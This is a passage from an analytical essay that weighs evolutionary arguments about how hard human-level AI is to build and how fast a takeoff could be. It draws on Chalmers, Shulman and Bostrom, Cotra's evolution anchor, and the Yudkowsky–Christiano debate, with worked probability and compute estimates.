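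The human figure also needs care, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements, and to 77 percent when they also required a clear gap between the scores. Experts apparently can't predict much about a typical pair of proposals either, or at least they don't predict the same things. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so TASTE measures whether a model shares experts' opinions, which may be wrong. The models did somewhat better when the two proposals addressed different questions, and Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 such pairs.

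Together with the results of Chen and colleagues, this suggests that much of current AI systems' success at research comes from being able to test their ideas. They can propose a hundred sensible methods in a day or two, but they are not much better than chance at picking the one an expert would choose.

### Does improvement still run on selection?

A critic such as Kruel could take all this as confirmation that AI has moved selection into data centres without replacing it. The most successful self-improving systems generate variants, test them and keep the good ones, and their designers name them after Darwin. AlphaEvolve performs worse without its evolutionary loop, and the agents beat human experts when they had 150 attempts and the experts had one.

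One can also read the same results as evidence that little selection remains to be done. The DGM more than doubled its score in 80 rounds, each of which could change many interdependent lines of code at once. A search that altered code at random would have needed far more rounds. The DGM needed so few mainly because the language model rules out nearly all the useless variants before anyone tests them.

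The evidence favours the second reading on how many trials are needed and the first on whether they are needed at all. *Frontis-MA1* shows that better proposals help even when the search stays the same, and the practised hyperagents needed far fewer rounds than fresh ones to produce a decent grader. But none of these systems works without tests, because a reasonable plan can still fail. The hyperagent that overcorrected had a reasonable plan, and its failure was apparent only from its score.

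Slow tests would still limit such systems. Testing 150 methods with half an hour of training each takes 75 hours, or 15 hours if five agents work in parallel. If each method needed a three-day trial, the same search would take 450 days, or 90 with five agents. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in their own field, because some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. Research on preventing these faults could therefore fall behind research on making the systems more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast experimental results, but this would help only if the forecasts were much better than the judgements in *TASTE*.

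The difficulty of improving AI systems is clearest in robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares improving a robot with improving software. A coding agent can run many tests at once and restore an earlier version if one goes wrong. Each attempt by a robot takes time, a person or machine has to put the objects back, and the robot's grippers wear out. Restoring its earlier software doesn't repair a cup it has broken. The result of an attempt may also be uncertain, because a sensor can register a firm grip when the robot is barely touching the object, and the robot may then learn to repeat the mistake.

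Engineers can avoid some of this by letting robots practise in simulation, as Zhang and colleagues did with a four-legged robot, but a simulation helps only as far as it matches the real world. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots' experience improved their behaviour, and others in which it improved their learning procedure. They found none that isolated a gain from recursion, in which a system that has become better at improving itself then produces its own next improvement.

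## What evolution's success shows about how hard intelligence is to build

Long before AI systems could do research, people argued from evolution that somebody would eventually build ones that could. That claim matters less now that capable AI exists. But people also use the evolutionary argument to judge how hard intelligence is to build in general, and the argument has a flaw that is easy to miss.

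### From evolved minds to built ones

Chalmers states the argument in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, though in 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. The words "mechanically and without miracles" exclude any help that engineers couldn't copy, including an extraordinary amount of luck. Such luck is much harder to rule out than miracles, which few people in this debate believe in.

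Shulman and Bostrom split this into two stricter arguments. One concerns the difficulty of the problem:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The other argument keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the rest with the claim that engineers will soon be able to simulate, within a human timescale, as much selection as the evolution of intelligence required. They could then evolve an intelligent program on a computer without understanding how it works.

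Premise 3 of the argument from difficulty needs support from outside evolution, because engineers and natural selection are good at different things. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, points out that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but manageable for people. The agile flight of a dragonfly, by contrast, evolved but is hard for engineers. Anyone defending the premise therefore needs some reason to think that intelligence is a problem engineers are good at. But someone confident enough of that would expect engineers to succeed even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

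Premise 2 looks almost trivial, since evolution did produce human intelligence. It is the premise with the flaw.

### What every observer would see

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In the easy one, simple improvements lead all the way from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence arises on most planets that have life. In the hard one, workable designs are so rare that intelligence arises on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets.

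In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers evolved. *Observer selection effects* lists possible coincidences behind human existence, including an unusually stable star, a stabilising moon and a chemical fluke that produced the first cells. Every intelligent species would find such a list in its past, however rare intelligent species were.

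The observation selection effect does not undermine all evidence from evolution. Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is a good sign that it isn't extremely hard. The same reasoning fails for human intelligence, because there would be no people on a planet where it hadn't evolved.

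### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The two leading answers are:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** each observer should reason as though chosen at random from some reference class, such as all intelligent beings.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** given that they exist, observers should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. People usually combine it with SSA.

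Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up and wonders how the coin fell.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely at first, because somebody would be wondering in either case. Suppose the person then learns that her room is number 7. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but had only a 1 percent chance if it fell tails. The probability of heads rises to

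1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 100/101 ≈ 99 percent

Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Learning the room number cancels this, so she ends up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

The same rules apply to planets. Suppose a galaxy has a million planets with life, and we initially think it equally likely that intelligence is easy to evolve, arising on 100,000 of them, or hard, arising on only 10. Assume each civilisation has the same number of people. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence leaves the probability that intelligence is easy at 50 percent, because every intelligent being lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Under SIA, the odds become 10,000 to 1 in favour of easy, because there would then be 10,000 times as many people.

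With the original figure of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, SIA favors the easy possibility so strongly that even if biologists found evidence that made the hard possibility a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, someone who accepted SIA should hardly change their mind. This would rescue premise 2, but many people will find it suspicious that a principle about counting observers can settle a question of biology almost regardless of the biological evidence. SIA also has the stranger implication that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

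SIA favours hypotheses on which many people see, as we do, a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce intelligence and a sky with no sign of anyone else. It therefore doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer civilisations would arise as late as ours, and earlier ones might already have settled the Earth.

### Octopuses and crows

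Under SSA, our own existence is not evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so anyone who relies on SSA needs evidence that observers would not necessarily see. Clever animals outside the human lineage provide some, because humans could have evolved on a planet where every other animal was stupid.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

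In the galaxy example, suppose that separate clever species would appear on 80 percent of civilised planets if intelligence is easy, and on 20 percent if it is hard. Finding them on Earth raises the probability that it is easy, under SSA, from 50 percent to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent

The percentages are invented, but they show why an octopus can count for more than a human here.

This evidence doesn't settle whether human-level intelligence is easy to evolve, though. Shulman gives three possible explanations for the cleverness of octopuses and crows. Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. There may be a very hard step between a crow's intelligence and a human's. Or their worm-like common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, which all its descendants inherited. Something similar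 happened with eyes, which evolved many times in different forms but all use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had.

Clever animals may also think in ways that would never scale up to human level, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being on the way to general intelligence. The fact that no other species on Earth has reached human level proves little, since the first to do so may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction.

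### Picking locks against the clock

The timing of evolution is further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in the 1980s that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear. Shulman and Bostrom give estimates of about 5.5 billion years for that period, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If intelligence typically took only a few million years to evolve, its late appearance on Earth would be odd. If it typically took far longer than the Earth has, it would arise on only a few planets, by luck, and on some of those it would arise late. Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer, which counts against premise 2.

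The economist Robin Hanson extended this with an example about locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one success, the sorted times are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell from these times that one of the other three was a hundred times harder than another, because all three had to open unusually fast for the attempt to succeed.

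In evolution, a hard step is one that would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. The origin of life and the first nervous systems are candidates. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed with at least a fifth of their time left, as the Earth did, is therefore

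0.8ⁿ

This probability is about half with three hard steps, 21 percent with seven, and only about 1 percent with twenty. So there were probably not many more than seven hard steps, and almost certainly not hundreds.

The same model makes it unlikely that many hard steps came recently. Suppose there were seven, the last of them around the arrival of humans. The other six could have fallen at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that at least one fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is

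6 × 6 million ÷ 4.4 billion ≈ 0.8 percent

This is encouraging for AI, because engineers may not have to repeat early hard steps. They already have computers and electricity, so they don't need to invent cells or a way to power them.

However, the model limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one is. Seven steps that each had a 1 in 10¹⁴³ chance would make intelligence as rare as in the hard possibility, and the timing would look the same. One such step could still lie between apes and humans. The evidence from timing and from clever animals therefore rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not some extreme ones. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similarly mixed conclusion, that SIA strongly supports premise 2 while SSA gives it perhaps moderate support.

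### Replaying evolution on a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also works only if engineers have enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much they would need to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They count neurons rather than organisms because most of the computation would go into running each evolved mind to find out how good it is.

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. Giving each of them as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴ neurons.
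2. Adding other animals raises this to perhaps 10²⁵. Human beings hardly matter. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.
3. Squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion times faster than life, which is like running 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.
4. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one up to 10,000 times as many again. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as many as the simple one.

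Their result is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, kept up for a year. The upper figure follows from these steps. The lowest figure for a neuron, one operation per second, gives 10³⁴ rather than 10³¹, so the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low unless it includes some further reduction. Even the published lower end is far beyond the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the rate computers had been improving, a century would have added about 15 zeros to that number, just enough to reach the bottom of the published range.

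Engineers could probably build intelligence with far fewer resources than evolution used, because natural selection was an inefficient way to search for it. Much of that selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Even where intelligence helped, it used energy and delayed maturity, and it was of little use to animals that were likely to die young. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers could select for reasoning directly, with tests that gradually get harder.

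Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Whether the argument succeeds depends on where in that range the true figure falls, and they doubt the savings would be large enough.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a related estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, explains that Cotra used the brain as a "proof of concept" and considered six ways to measure the computation behind it. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a single brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor counts the computation all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

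Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor, with 10²¹ individuals alive at a time and 10,000 operations per second in each. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations per second, so the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

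This is a total, whereas the range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ is a rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the range corresponds to totals between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹. Cotra's figure lies towards the lower end. The number 10²⁵ appears in both estimates, but it stands for neurons in one and operations per second in the other.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent in the final forecast. Sempere objects that the anchor leaves out the animals' environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so replaying evolution would mean simulating the environment too. This could add very little computation if a world like that of the video game *Minecraft* were enough, at around 500 billion operations per second. If the simulation needed a realistic planet, the environment could take many orders of magnitude more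 computation than everything else. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* likewise argues that the bound may be far too low, while *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes a slightly lower estimate, 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom thought a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better for evolving intelligence than a copy of nature. Language models support this view to some extent, since they learned mostly from text rather than in a simulated natural environment. But the people who wrote that text lived in the real world, so the models learned some of what those people knew about it without anyone having to simulate it.

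### The computation behind current AI

Among the models in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models that have an estimate of training computation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest. About half of the models have no estimate, including many of the newest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations over its whole training, which is a total, like Cotra's figure.

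*My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that Anthropic's Mythos model took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A group of chips capable of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would perform about that many in three months at 40 percent of capacity.

| | Rate (operations per second) | Duration | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of evolution, low estimate | 10³¹ | 1 year | 3 × 10³⁸ |
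| Replay of evolution, high estimate | 10⁴⁴ | 1 year | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Evolution anchor | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Mythos, outside guess | 4 × 10²⁰, at 40 percent use | 3 months | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Cotra's total is about a hundred trillion times the estimated training computation for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a single training run would match Cotra's total in about 20 years. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and 20 more years of that would make such a run about 80 billion times as expensive as today's, so replaying evolution in full is still impractical.

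It also turned out to be unnecessary for building highly capable AI. The engineers' apparent saving of 14 orders of magnitude is well within the range of 5 to 25, but the two aren't directly comparable, because that range was for evolving a mind from scratch. The engineers used gradient descent instead, and started from text that evolved brains had written. The total for GPT-6 Astra therefore leaves out some of evolution's computation.

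### What the argument still does

Existing AI systems are better evidence of feasibility than evolution is, at least for what they can already do. They also avoid the selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if every attempt to build AI had failed. The success of engineers therefore counts against the idea that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare, at least when there is human writing to learn from. It doesn't show that intelligence was easy for evolution, since engineers can build things, such as nuclear reactors, that evolution could not easily have produced.

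The evolutionary argument remains useful for abilities that machines lack. A woman's brain uses 270 kilocalories a day, or about 13 watts, so human-level thought must be physically possible on very little power. Humans also show that a single system can learn to cook, climb and repair a bicycle. Evolution's success shows that these abilities are possible, but not that engineers are close to building them.

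The argument gives no such assurance about intelligence far above the human level, because evolution has not produced any that we know of. Chalmers therefore uses it only to argue that human-level AI will arrive, and relies on other premises for what comes after. One is that people will create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce something more intelligent. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents still cannot produce geniuses at will. Machine learning seems much more extendible, but the reasons to think so come from experience with software, not from evolution.

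Knowing that intelligence can be built is even less useful for predicting how fast it would then increase. If evolution shows that building intelligence takes at most 10⁴¹ operations and a billion years, the rise from human-level to far greater intelligence could still take a week, a decade or three centuries. Chalmers's case for a fast rise depends on hardware much faster than the brain and on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Evolution's success supports neither assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the limits of current methods and the speed of capability gains as separate disputes.

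We might learn a little more from the order of the hard steps. If they all came early, for instance with the first nervous systems, the path from simple brains to human ones was comparatively easy. Shulman suggests that there might then be little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and human-level AI. But this conclusion depends on the particular course evolution took, and the mere fact that evolution produced intelligence would not support it.

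## What the rise of humans shows about the speed of takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff often point to the last few million years of human evolution. Apes with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's gave rise to people who landed on the Moon, although the brain changed fairly little. If machines are similar, a modest improvement to an AI somewhat below the human level might take it far above that level.

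Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He asks how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It would keep growing if k was above 1 and die away if k was below 1. Similarly, self-improvement with k well below 1 would soon stop. With k just above 1, AI would grow much as the world economy does, by a fairly steady percentage. An intelligence explosion requires k to be well above 1 and each round of improvement to be short.

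### The hominid argument

Yudkowsky thinks the history of human ancestors suggests a large k. In outline:

1. Natural selection improved hominid brains by keeping useful mutations, and it worked in essentially the same way throughout.
2. Later improvements did not take much longer than earlier ones.
3. So improving a brain did not get much harder on the way to the human level, and there is no known reason why it should suddenly get harder just above it.
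4. Selection pushed from outside at a roughly steady rate. An AI that redesigned itself would push harder as it improved, so it would climb the same curve ever faster.

The evidence for step 2 is the fossil record. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each transition had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second would have lasted 32 million years. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers and that progress in intelligence is hard to quantify. But a graph of brain size against time looks straight or bends slightly upwards, which one would not expect if progress had been getting much harder.

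He finds another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little by that stage, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, when light gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. The growth in brain size shows at most that the returns did not fall sharply. It doesn't give a value for k, and Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours, which suggests that there was no strong selection for larger brains late in human evolution.

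Step 4 also needs a link between evolution and engineering. Yudkowsky argues that if selection could improve something step by step, engineers with foresight should be able to improve it more easily. For example, freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless, but people invented them without difficulty. The argument is plausible as a general rule, though engineers still struggle to match a dragonfly's flight.

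### Selection for other things

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the main defender of a gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

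Christiano's answer to the hominid argument is that, most of the time, selection did not favour the abilities that later made humans so powerful. Chimpanzees did not reproduce more by doing science or building up technology. In a passage that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano concludes that a few small tweaks to a chimpanzee could well have made it far more capable of both. Similarly, a dog breeder who has always selected for speed and then switches to herding will probably see quick progress at first, because the easy improvements are still available. That early progress is weak evidence of how hard it is to keep improving a good sheepdog.

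AI developers, on the other hand, have wanted useful systems all along, so they should find the easy improvements early, and an AI roughly as capable as a chimpanzee should already be worth paying for. On this view, there would be plenty of valuable but limited AI before any AI transformed the world.

People may not make every simple, powerful change to their AI systems as soon as they can. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replies that what a search selects for matters more than how skillfully it is done. The commenter argues that culture did little for an animal's fitness in the short run, so evolution did not select for it, but that culture is very useful and people select for usefulness. The commenter would therefore still expect a gradual takeoff even if developers searched as clumsily as evolution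 does.

That reply works best where usefulness rises steadily with ability, and less well for abilities that are useful only in combination. An AI that can do most of a research project but needs a person's help every few hours may speed up the work only a little. A small further improvement could remove that need, and the developer could then run a thousand copies day and night.

So far, AI has mostly followed Christiano's pattern, and has done so quickly. It was very useful to Anthropic's researchers well before it could replace them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from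 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

In his earlier essay, Yudkowsky treated selection pressure on hominids as roughly constant. By 2013 he accepts that it probably focused more and more on brains, since wits are much more likely to decide a contest between humans than one between scorpions. He even considers what would follow if the pressure had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. He replies that evolution would more or less have stopped if successive improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. One with a thousandth of that advantage would take 875,000 generations, or about 22 million years, and its chance of spreading at all would fall from 6 percent to 0.006 percent.

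This sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage that each improvement brought, but an AI redesigning itself needs to think better, and a very small improvement in thinking can bring a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this can happen if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. Culture could have the same effect, because the more a group knows, the more its members gain from being slightly better learners, even if each improvement in learning is no bigger than the last.

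### Culture

Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that intelligence alone doesn't explain human success. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Arctic. Their commander was on his fourth Arctic trip, and the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but the whole crew died. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In 1861 the members of an expedition across Australia watched Aboriginal people grind the seeds of the nardoo plant and did the same, but without roasting them first. The cakes they made were filling but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

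The members of these expeditions had human brains, but they lacked cumulative culture, the stock of techniques that people build up over generations by copying and slightly improving what others do. Levy adds that people seem to have evolved to copy. In one experiment, adults used a rake with its teeth down to pull in sweets, so that many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the inefficient method. Copying without asking why worked badly in this case, but it is a good way to learn how to prepare nardoo.

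The timing also fits a cultural explanation. Human achievements have grown enormously over the last 50,000 years, while intelligence has probably changed much less since *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago. If culture accounts for most of those achievements, the gap between chimpanzees and astronauts is much weaker evidence of what a slightly better brain can do.

Levy infers that AI relying on processing power alone might not outthink people. But he concedes that AI systems could learn from human culture and build up a culture of their own. Language models have since learned from human culture by training on human writing, so his reassurance doesn't apply to them. However, they have already absorbed a large part of that culture, so they can't make the same leap again simply by discovering it.

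Yudkowsky considers whether culture was a one-time gain. He first objects that culture and brains worked together. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also thinks people may have barely begun to share knowledge. They talk slowly and misunderstand one another, while AI systems could copy a skill exactly or run thousands of Einsteins who read each other's thoughts. But he admits that the first small amount of sharing may matter far more than all the rest. A thousand people who pass on 1 percent of what they learn might well achieve more than a hundred million who pass on nothing. Yet it would not follow that a thousand perfect sharers would achieve more than a hundred million ordinary ones. He then cites the printing press as evidence that better communication still brought gains long after speech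 and writing, though this evidence is weak because the industrial revolution that followed had many other causes.

His better reply, from his earlier essay, is that culture achieved all this without changing the brain, whereas an AI could use its gains to build itself a bigger or faster one. If so, the human record understates what a self-improving system might do, whether culture or intelligence produced most of the gains. But the record then provides no evidence about this kind of self-improvement, since no hominid ever went through it.

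### Learning that dies with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has a more mechanical explanation. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but when a generation dies nearly all of it is lost, and only a slight change in the genes remains. Once humans could pass on even a little of what they had learned, progress jumped. Pope estimates the size of the jump by supposing that a brain makes two small adjustments per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

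2 × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

If one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, that leaves

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

adjustments per generation, while evolution makes one. Pope concludes that culture gathers information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The figure is very rough. It treats an adjustment in one brain as worth at least as much as the combined effect of all the births and deaths in a generation. Hledík and colleagues' limit on selection came to 600 bits per generation in the earlier example. If each adjustment in the brain is worth one bit, culture would be only about 210 times faster than selection at that limit. But even a factor of 210 would be enough to produce an abrupt change on an evolutionary timescale, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

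Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste for a new system to exploit. Developers don't run millions of separate learning processes, delete the results and keep a slight change to the starting point. They put most of their computation into training one large model. They do usually start each new model afresh, but the loss is small because each uses so much more computation than its predecessor. If every model uses five times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used

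1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would be like training the newest model for 25 percent longer.

The way people use AI still involves some of the kind of waste Pope describes. An agent that spends hours working on a problem often loses what it learned when the session ends, unless it takes good notes. The hyperagents' memory and the records that group-evolving agents share are attempts to preserve such knowledge. How much developers could gain from preserving it is unclear.

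Pope accepts that takeoff could still be fast, because AI systems could do AI research or collect their own training data. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did. More importantly, he thinks people should study these mechanisms directly, since evolution involved neither.

### Processes, minds and effects

The evolutionary analogy can compare three separate things: the process that searches for a mind, the mind it finds, and what that mind goes on to do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes the search from the mind, with evolution and human engineers as the searchers.

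Yudkowsky starts from effects, such as the Moon landing, and infers how much better human minds are than those of apes. He then compares evolution with a self-improving AI as search processes. The inference from effects to minds is the most doubtful step, because no single mind reached the Moon, and Levy's explorers show how little an intelligent person can do without other people's knowledge. Christiano's objection is about what the search process selected for. Pope's is about how the search process and the minds interact, since minds learned over a lifetime but evolution did not pass on what they learned.

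The force of Pope's objection also depends on which part of AI development is compared to evolution. Some people compare gradient descent to evolution and the trained model to humans, who suddenly raced ahead. Pope's objection mainly concerns this version. The hominid argument above instead compares human researchers, and later the AI itself, to evolution. Pope's objection counts against that version less directly, by attributing to culture some of the human success that the argument attributes to better brains.

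### Hanson's preference for tested abstractions

Hanson doubts that we can learn much from arguments like these, whichever conclusion they support. In his debate with Yudkowsky he said that people should test an abstraction where they have plenty of data before they rely on it where they have little. Economists had tested ideas like diminishing returns on farms, factories and whole countries, but nobody had tested "recursive self-improvement", since no clear case existed. Hanson therefore preferred to model "ems", computer emulations of human brains, because economists already know a good deal about human workers. He estimated that if factories could manufacture workers, the world economy might double in between a month and a year.

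Yudkowsky objected that this model left out bigger, faster and better-designed minds, and so implied that they would add little. Hanson answered that every model omits important things and that omitting something doesn't mean treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but still thought the omission would make Hanson's forecasts too low.

He also complained that everyone who reasons from past cases chooses different ones. Hanson compared AI to the arrival of farming, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online commenter compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the hominid argument.

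Abstractions can also fail outside the range in which they were tested. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that described past population growth with a curve rising to infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. Hanson's rule would not have prevented this mistake on its own, because the curve fitted the known data. But the rule does give a good reason to prefer measurements of AI research to those of fossils, since AI research is much closer to what people want to predict.

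### How much the human record should count

We can put rough numbers on this. Let "fast returns" mean that improvements in intelligence keep bringing gains at least as large as before, well beyond the human level, and "slow returns" mean that the gains soon shrink. Thorstad argues for a low starting probability of fast returns, because the sustained growth that a Singularity requires is so unusual. Suppose someone starts at 10 percent for fast returns, or odds of 1 to 9.

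If a record like the human one is twice as likely under fast returns as under slow, the odds of fast returns become 2 to 9, or a probability of 18 percent. If it is ten times as likely, they become 10 to 9, or 53 percent. The result depends heavily on this ratio, and nothing in the fossil record settles which value is right.

The rival explanations reduce both figures. Suppose that if none of them is right, the record has a 50 percent chance under fast returns and a 5 percent chance under slow returns. If one of them is right, it has a 50 percent chance either way, because changing selection or culture would have produced it anyway. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that one of them is right should put its chance under slow returns at

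0.4 × 5 percent + 0.6 × 50 percent = 32 percent

The record is then only about 1.6 times (50 ÷ 32) as likely under fast returns, instead of ten times. The same discount reduces a factor of two to 1.25.

| Starting probability of fast returns | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2, discounted | Factor of 10, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 53 percent | 12 percent | 15 percent |
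| 50 percent | 67 percent | 91 percent | 56 percent | 61 percent |

Whether the original factor was two or ten makes little difference after the discount. Even if slow returns could not have produced the record without a rival explanation, the factor could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. The probability of the rival explanations matters far more. If it were 20 percent instead of 60, a factor of ten would be discounted to 3.6, which would raise a starting probability of 10 percent to 28 percent.

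All these inputs are guesses. The calculation also assumes that the rival explanations are equally likely under fast and slow returns, and it ignores the observer selection effect, which guarantees that every observer has some such history. But 20 percent seems too low for the rival explanations, because natural selection probably did change its targets and people without culture do badly in the Arctic. On these numbers, the human record modestly supports fast returns but isn't enough by itself to make them likely.

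### Measuring the returns directly

Recent models of takeoff estimate the returns from AI research itself. Their central quantity, usually written r, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes

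2^(1 − r)

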